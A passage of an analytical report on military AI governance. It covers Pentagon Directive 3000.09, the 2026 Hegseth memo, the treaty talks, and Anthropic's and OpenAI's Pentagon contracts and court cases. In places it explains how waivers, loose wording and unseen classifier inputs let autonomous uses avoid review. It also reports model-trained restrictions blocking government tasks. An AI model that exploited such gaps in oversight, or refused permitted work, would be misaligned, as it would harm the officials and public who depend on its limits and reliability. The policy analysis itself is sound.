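The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. An autonomous drone that selects people as targets needs the senior review, but the reviewers may approve it.

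In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The directive does not define urgency or specify how long a waiver lasts. The 2012 version exempted the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version drops that exemption, but a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover still requires the armed services to review the legality of these weapons.

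Congress requires the Pentagon to report some of what it does under the directive. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace these requirements through three National Defense Authorization Acts, the yearly laws that set American defence policy. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must tell the committees about any waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. These requirements help Congress detect how the directive is being used, but they inform the committees and not the public, and none lets Congress stop a weapon.

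### What the review has stopped

In 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required the senior review. This can be interpreted in at least three ways.

It is hard to believe that nobody could build a weapon that needed it, because Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s, according to Just Security. American engineers could presumably have built something similar by 2019 if the armed forces had asked.

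The rule may instead have deterred proposals. A programme manager who needs three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to sign off twice has a strong reason to leave the final decision with an operator. Anduril's Altius drones fit this explanation. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack. There are other good reasons to keep an operator, such as the risks of hacking and of hitting the wrong target, so their design can't show that the directive was responsible.

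Programme offices may also have interpreted the definitions in a way that kept their weapons out of the review. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether a swarm that then searches the area for individual tanks is still attacking the group that the operator selected. If it is, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt; otherwise, it needs the senior review.

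If the rule deterred proposals, an open-ended process worked almost like a ban for seven years without anyone having to refuse anything. If programme offices defined their weapons as exempt, the rule hardly applied. The Pentagon may hold records that would help settle which explanation is right, because the 2023 version calls for programmes to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. The number of weapons for which programmes claimed an exemption, and the number redesigned after programmes asked for advice, would be more informative than the number of refusals.

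There appears to be no later public count. In 2023, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). By July 2026, nobody had reported that the United States was fielding an offensive weapon of this kind, but the Pentagon had not directly denied it. There is also no publicly known case of the reviewers rejecting a weapon.

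### The January 2026 memo

In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, said it aimed to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he told officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification.

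The memo's section on "responsible AI", headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", does not mention the five principles. It objects to models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Google's April agreement and the Pentagon's disputes with other suppliers followed from this order. The Pentagon had no list of banned uses of its own, so the limits the memo removed were ones its suppliers had set.

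Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the memo did not explicitly rescind the older policy on human control, and warned that commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it. The article called that policy "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase. The Pentagon's wording was always looser, which made it easier to reconcile with the memo.

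The five principles also formally remain in force as part of Directive 3000.09. But the memo is hard to reconcile with at least one of them, which says AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses". Hegseth wanted to give general-purpose models to three million people and encourage them to experiment. He did not have to repeal the principle to do this, since it doesn't specify how well defined a use must be. He also ordered the chief digital and AI office to ensure that all existing AI policy guidance "aligns with" his memo, so the memo takes precedence over any guidance that conflicts with it.

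The memo's most important provision for the weapons review may be the monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which has authority "to waive non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is one such requirement. It says that only the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and a lawyer could argue that this specific rule overrides the board's general power. But the memo makes no exception for weapons, and there is no public record of how the Pentagon interprets it.

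Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up the board and is one of the three people who must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Everyone who reviews these weapons, or can waive the review, works under a secretary who has told them to remove obstacles.

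### Whether a statute would have held

A statutory ban would have been harder to set aside. In the memo, Hegseth gave the board power only over non-statutory requirements and demanded freedom only for lawful uses, so neither order would have covered a use that Congress had prohibited.

However, this is an argument for putting rules in statutes, and only partly for fixed lines. If the 2020 principles had contained a ban, Hegseth could have deleted it with another memo, much as Google deleted its list. But he would have had to delete it explicitly, whereas he could set the principles aside by not mentioning them. If the ban had been in Directive 3000.09, he would also have had to brief Congress about the deletion.

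An open standard in a statute has the opposite weakness, because the Pentagon could not waive it but could still decide what it means. The 2026 act already contains something like this, as it requires a Pentagon team to write a framework for assessing AI models that covers "compliance with ethical principles". Congress had therefore revived the subject about three weeks before Hegseth left it out. But the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major AI systems. If it meets its target of deploying new models within 30 days, it will have gone through many generations of them by then.

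The directive may soon change too. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, with no public sign of a new text by early December. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried, because his team had drafted it to adapt to new technology and because the armed forces want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

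### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, in June 2022. Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, it requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which may mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. This standard is flexible, much like the American one. An outside ethics panel advises the ministry but can't block a project.

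The British government has also said repeatedly that it does not have fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. This is only a statement of intention, though it sounds firmer than anything in the Pentagon's rules. Its meaning also depends on how "autonomous" is defined. British doctrine in 2017 described an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon could do that, so the statement did not rule out any weapon that anyone was about to build.

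In November 2024 the ministry issued a directive, JSP 936, to turn the principles into procedures. Each main part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, project teams assess ethical risks from an early stage, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The directive made the process more demanding but did not prohibit any additional types of weapon.

Britain does have one firm commitment. In its 2022 defence AI strategy, the government promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however the armed forces use AI in their strategic systems. The government could withdraw this promise without a vote in Parliament, but no official has the power to approve an exception.

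NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They overlap heavily with the Pentagon's list, and the main addition is lawfulness, which commits members to obey the national and international law that already binds them. NATO set up a review board the next year to help apply the principles, and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. But the members own most of the weapons and decide for themselves how to use them. NATO also works by consensus, so it was unlikely to agree on a ban that its largest member opposed.

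The American, British and NATO documents were flexible from the start, so none of them replaced an earlier ban. They may still have made firm rules seem less necessary, since governments that oppose a treaty can cite these documents as proof that they already act responsibly.

### The treaty talks

The main proposal for a fixed prohibition is a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, ban those designed or used to attack people, and restrict the rest. States have discussed the subject for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and states agreed to it before any army had put such lasers into regular use.

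The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, and the talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. At the conference's midpoint, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that wants a ban. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

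Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recorded how the text changed. A clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". At about 2:00 a.m. on Saturday, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

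Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia. He says that the United States helped Russia weaken earlier drafts, but that Russia made the final objections.

This resembles replacement more closely than anything in the Pentagon's record does, since a draft lost its reference to prohibitions and kept only a process. It doesn't quite meet the definition, because the deleted words committed states to negotiate about bans but did not ban any weapon. The words were lost because one government used a veto that the convention gives every member, not because reviewers gradually relaxed a flexible rule.

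Supporters could now negotiate elsewhere, as other states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. States can also leave such treaties, and in 2025 five European states near Russia decided to leave the one on landmines. But they had to do so openly and give six months' notice, which is much more than Hegseth needed to do to set aside the 2020 principles.

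### The military case against a ban

American officials have long argued that judgement suited to the circumstances protects civilians better than a general ban. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States wrote that autonomous functions could make weapons more accurate, show commanders more clearly where civilians are, and let munitions disarm themselves if they miss. They could also reduce the pressure on soldiers to shoot first in self-defence, because a commander who risks only a machine can wait before firing.

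The argument works well against a crude rule, such as a treaty banning every weapon that selects its own target. Such a treaty would stop a warship from using an automatic system against a salvo of missiles, even in an empty sea and with only seconds for the crew to react. It would still allow an artillery officer to fire unguided shells into a town, because a person had chosen the target. The shelling would kill more civilians even though it was under greater human control.

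The argument works less well against the Red Cross proposal, which would restrict the warship's defences without banning them. Opponents of a narrow ban on weapons that attack people would have to show that such weapons harm fewer civilians than human soldiers would under the same conditions, and there is no good public evidence either way. The argument also assumes that commanders have enough time and information to exercise judgement. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who has asked Hegseth to explain his plans for the directive, told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war.

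The war with Iran is a difficult case for supporters of both fixed prohibitions and flexible processes. In its first days, American forces struck a girls' school that was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, during a campaign in which AI helped identify targets. If a person approved the strike, as Pentagon policy is supposed to ensure, human judgement did not protect the children. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have protected them either, because it would not cover software that recommends targets to a human officer. Directive 3000.09 has the same gap, since it governs weapon systems and not the analysis before a strike.

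### The 2027 defence act

Congress has come closer to a fixed prohibition than the diplomats in Geneva. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence act that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted the wording, which largely follows a Democratic bill. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive the prohibition, because it would be a statutory requirement.

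The ban would cover only the decision to launch. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. A president could still decide on the basis of an AI system's warning of an attack and its list of recommended targets. The ban probably attracted so little opposition because the Pentagon did not plan to do what it would prohibit. American nuclear policy in 2022 already promised to keep a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The ban would still be useful, because a later administration would need a new law to reverse that policy.

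For other weapons, the Senate draft would write into law the existing review and the existing open standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. Systems would have to keep records of how they select targets, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures and near misses. This is roughly the path from principles to rules that Schuett and colleagues recommended for AI companies. But the draft doesn't specify how much thought a person must give to an attack. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

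In the House, by contrast, a subcommittee text in the Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would order the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and extend its policies to AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about the use of force. That would begin to close the gap that the Iranian school strike exposed, through "risk-informed requirements" that the Pentagon would write for itself.

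Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy in this field may be out of date within six months. This is a fair objection to writing test procedures into a statute, but a weak objection to the nuclear ban, because better technology would not obviously make it wise to let a machine start a nuclear war.

Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the act, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. Congress had not finished the act by the start of December, so the nuclear ban was not yet law.

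Neither chamber is trying to slow the adoption of autonomous weapons. The Senate draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee, would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced his own plan for such a command in September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command should begin operating by October 2027. The command's planners want Congress to give it new powers, but they wrote on 30 November that without legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

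## The Pentagon's 2026 contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave the best-known refusal of Hegseth's "any lawful use" order. Its terms prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic kept both bans and lost the Pentagon as a customer. OpenAI then signed a contract that permits all lawful purposes but, according to OpenAI, still protects the same two limits. Google could delete its weapons ban on its own, but the Pentagon needed Anthropic's consent to remove the bans from their contract.

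### Anthropic's two bans

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of their terms. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for commercial customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but the two bans applied throughout.

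Both bans leave some room for interpretation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals described a use that "lethal autonomous warfare" would clearly cover, in which Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for attack are met and launches the strike. Software that recommends targets to an officer, who then decides, seems to fall outside the ban. The ban on "mass" surveillance likewise leaves room for watching particular people.

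Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems. It handed over a finished model and could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores. It would learn of a breach only if the Pentagon or a contractor told it. For two years the Pentagon seemed comfortable with these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

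The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the platform that later launched with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not the two bans.

The bans may not have been fixed. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The court treated this as an offer to permit exceptions. If Michael's account is accurate, Anthropic was proposing conditional limits that it could waive itself.

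The offer may have made the bans harder for the Pentagon to accept. A commander can plan around a flat ban by using other software for that task, but one who might get an exception has to rely on someone at the company to respond. Michael later complained that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", citing the offer as evidence. The court found no sign that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policies.

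### The refusal and the designations

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps force it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

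Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

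The formal letters, which Anthropic received on 4 March, were narrower. They barred Claude from Pentagon work but left contractors free to use it for other customers. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. Quartz (2026) reported that the government had never before used the label against an American company.

The negotiations had not quite ended when the letters arrived. That day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," two days after signing the memo that described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat.

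### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI also published what it called the relevant contract language, which is more qualified than the list.

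| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those allowed by a usage policy written for the Pentagon | "All lawful purposes" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance |
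| Other high-stakes decisions | Not among the two disputed bans | None for which the same authorities require human approval |
| Exceptions | Anthropic apparently offered to consider them | No procedure in the published clauses |
| What the company can see | Neither the prompts nor the uses | Enough, according to OpenAI, to verify its red lines |

### What the weapons clause forbids

OpenAI's red line covers any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the contract prohibits only *independently* directing a weapon, and only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The prohibition therefore depends on another rule that requires human control. The contract cites Directive 3000.09, whose standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than human control.

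Suppose the Pentagon wants OpenAI's model to direct a drone that searches a valley for armoured vehicles and attacks any it finds, without asking an operator. The directive requires senior officials to review the weapon. They may decide that a commander exercises appropriate judgement by studying the valley and choosing when to launch. The drone then complies with Department policy, which does not require human control of the individual attacks, so the clause does not stop OpenAI's model from directing them.

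OpenAI could reply that "human judgment" is a form of "human control". Courts try to avoid interpretations that leave a clause with no effect, and the weapons clause has little effect if the directive never triggers it. But under this reading, the clause forbids only attacks without an "appropriate" level of judgment, and Pentagon officials decide what is appropriate. The contract therefore replaces OpenAI's fixed red line with an open-ended standard applied by the Pentagon.

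The clause would matter more where a rule clearly requires a human to make the decision, as American policy on launching nuclear weapons does. In that case, the contract would bar OpenAI's model from making it. If the Pentagon fielded the drone without the required review, it would probably also breach the contract, because the general permission covers only uses consistent with applicable law and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

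The contract also requires AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" to be rigorously tested before deployment. This may only restate the directive, but it would be an odd requirement to include if the parties had agreed to keep the model out of autonomous weapons altogether.

The contract narrows the third red line in much the same way. OpenAI says this red line rules out high-stakes automated decisions, but the contract prohibits them only if existing law or policy requires a human to approve them. Automated scoring, for example, is not prohibited by this clause if there is no such requirement.

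### The surveillance clause and "intentionally"

The original surveillance clause relied mostly on existing law. It required the Pentagon's handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and several intelligence laws. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring", but nearly any official programme has some constraints. Obeying the law did not obviously prevent the Pentagon from analysing data bought from commercial brokers.

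On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition to its Pentagon contract under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data.

This is an improvement. "Shall not" is mandatory, unlike the "should not" in Google's later agreement, and the reference to purchased data covers the most obvious gap in the law. In one respect the wording is stricter than Anthropic's, because it does not require the surveillance to be "mass", so deliberately tracking a single American would breach it.

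The word "intentionally" weakens this protection. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts using a large set of phone-location records. The model builds profiles of 4,000 people, 900 of whom turn out to be Americans. The analyst was looking for the dealer's network and did not set out to monitor Americans, so the Pentagon could argue that no intentional domestic surveillance took place. That argument would be harder to make if the analyst then searched the 900 profiles by name. But the profiles would already exist, and the added wording has no rule on whether the Pentagon must delete them.

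According to the court, Anthropic had raised this problem among its objections, saying that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A ban on intentional surveillance does not cover unintended collection, and is also hard to enforce because a log can show what an analyst asked for but often not why.

The opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", are also ambiguous. They may only explain where the ban comes from, but a government lawyer could argue that they limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. The reference to purchased data would then have much less effect. OpenAI's reading is more natural, because the added text's stated purpose is to avoid doubt and it specifically mentions data that the government can buy legally.

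The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This may be the most useful surveillance term, because OpenAI can check whether an agency has an account much more easily than it can check what an analyst intended.

### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI's main reply to critics is that the contract is only one of several protections. OpenAI runs the model on cloud servers, not on "edge" devices such as drones. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Staff with security clearances help the government use the system, and OpenAI could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. OpenAI also argues that Anthropic relied too heavily on usage policies.

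The criticism has some merit. Anthropic's bans were firmer on paper, but it could not have detected a violation. OpenAI can run classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious requests, and can update them as it learns. If the classifiers work on classified traffic as OpenAI says they do, OpenAI has a way to detect violations that Anthropic lacked. Outsiders can't check this because the government redacted the contract's section on oversight.

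The cloud restriction is probably firmer than the weapons clause, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model on a distant server. OpenAI goes further and says that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", but that is true only of weapons that must work without a connection. A model in the cloud could assign targets to a drone swarm over a working data link without anyone having to approve each attack. The protection would then depend on OpenAI's classifiers and staff.

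OpenAI also says that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the government can't loosen the limits by changing them. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for the directive, 25 January 2023, but not for "Department policy". Several of the surveillance laws have years in their names, but lawyers use those names even when they mean the law as later amended. This matters because Trump has ordered a revision of the directive. But even if the contract does preserve the 2023 version, that version's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" was already flexible.

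### Who should set the limits

The government's objection was mainly about authority. Hegseth told Anthropic that suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon, and wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop funding a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* used the term "reverse regulation" for private firms setting terms for public institutions. It said such terms are usually legal and common, but argued that companies should not use their leverage to settle basic questions of privacy and national security.

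Another objection is that soldiers who have built a plan around Claude need to know that it will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of software that a mission depends on. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court.

Anthropic accepted much of this. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic was therefore claiming only a right to decide what it sold, much as an arms maker can refuse to sell cluster bombs without claiming command of the army. The comparison is weaker if only one company can supply the weapon, but Hegseth himself said he had plenty of other vendors.

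Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law lags behind what AI can do. Congress and the courts wrote the rules when it took many people to piece together one person's life from scattered records. If a model can do this for millions of people at once, "lawful" use includes far more than lawmakers considered. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake would be.

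The argument about weapons is easier to defend, because manufacturers know how their products fail and routinely warn customers against unsafe uses. But this argument should weaken as the models improve, and the ban should then end unless Anthropic finds another reason for it. The argument about surveillance raises the harder question of who should act while the law is out of date. The government's appeal to democracy is most convincing when Congress has considered a use and allowed it. When Congress hasn't considered a use, "any lawful use" mostly leaves the decision to the executive branch. Even so, it would be better for Congress to update the law than for the public to depend on whatever terms a company offers.

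### The March injunction and the August judgment

Anthropic sued on 9 March in federal courts in California and Washington. The California case challenged the orders from Trump and Hegseth and a designation under section 3252, a procurement law for military systems. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin suspended the orders and the designation with a preliminary injunction. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers by lawful means.

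On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system.

Lin's reasoning depended heavily on what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. Michael's four-page memo had warned of "backdoors" and of Claude being disabled during an operation. The government produced no evidence of such access and eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's friendly email of 4 March, or with the government's later talks about using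 Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The Washington case concerned the designation under section 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a war. On 25 September, they upheld the designation two to one.

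The results differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" or "disrupt" its function, among other things. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that this broader definition doesn't require a bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

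The majority also considered Anthropic's control over future versions of Claude. Even if the company cannot change a model after delivering it, it trains restrictions into every new version, and the Pentagon needs new versions. The judges noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. According to the California record, one case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. The same record says the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it. Testing would not find every hidden restriction, but it makes a sudden refusal during a battle less likely than Michael's memo implied.

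A further reason was a dispute over a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role, reportedly in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Supervising a contract is awkward when a company cannot see how the customer uses its product. Anthropic had to ask, and the Pentagon then cited the question as a reason for distrust.

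The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that it had acted because of Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it had acted because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The second explanation is worse for companies that want to keep firm limits, since it means that the refusal alone was enough. But Lin's ruling would not have kept Anthropic's limits in force at the Pentagon either, because she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The courts disagreed about how much further than that the government could go.

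### The dissent and the rehearing petition

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny quotes her reasoning that "manipulate" appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage", and so means something intentionally subversive and deceptive, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic *did* fall within the definition. This is almost certainly a mistake, because it contradicts the quoted passage and would have given her little reason to dissent on that point. At the hearing in May, she had already called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

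Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Under its contract, OpenAI has kept full discretion over software that can block the Pentagon's requests while the system is running, which is more control than Anthropic ever had over Claude on military networks. If the law covers any supplier that may restrict a product's function, whatever its motive, OpenAI seems to fit the definition at least as well as Anthropic does. Unlike Anthropic, however, OpenAI accepted the lawful-use clause.

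CCIA, a technology trade association, called the precedent troubling for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements pointed to different threats. Judges disagree about how much such statements should count, so this argument may not persuade the court.

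Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. There was no public sign of a decision by early December, so the section 4713 designation remains in force.

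### What happened to deployment

Anthropic's bans clearly changed one deployment decision. By refusing to remove two sentences from its terms, the company gave up an agreement worth up to $200 million and risked losing much more. It told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Public goodwill may have offset some of the loss. The D.C. Circuit cited Amodei's remark to employees that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that Claude had reached second place in the app store.

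The effect on the military is much less clear. The Pentagon cancelled its Anthropic contracts, began removing Claude and bought from other companies, including OpenAI and Google. Across its suppliers as a group, the result was similar to replacement, since contracts that permit all lawful uses with various qualifications replaced a contract with two firm bans. It was not replacement in the strict sense, because no document lost a limit the way Google's principles did.

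Nobody has shown that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for either banned purpose. OpenAI said the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning it. If so, the bans may not have prevented any operations, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to impose them.

The Pentagon was still phasing Claude out when the war with Iran began. American forces used the targeting system Maven in the war, and it reportedly still used Claude when they struck the girls' school in Minab. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one.

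If Claude helped to select the school and an officer approved the strike, Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was not broken. If no officer reviewed the target, the ban may well have been broken, but Anthropic had no way of finding out. OpenAI's closer monitoring might not have helped either. If outdated data labelled the school a military facility, the input to a classifier that screens for forbidden uses would have looked like an ordinary request about a lawful target.

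## The European Union: deleted red lines and banned practices

Several commentators on the Anthropic dispute argued that a legislature, rather than a supplier, should decide which uses of AI are off limits. The European Union's legislature has done so in its 2024 AI Act, whose Article 5 made a list of practices illegal from February 2025. About six years earlier, an expert group advising the EU had removed a similar list from its ethics guidelines.

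### How the guidelines lost their red lines

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the group's 52 members in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then to recommend policy. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, took on defining the "red lines". Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the two held several workshops and proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

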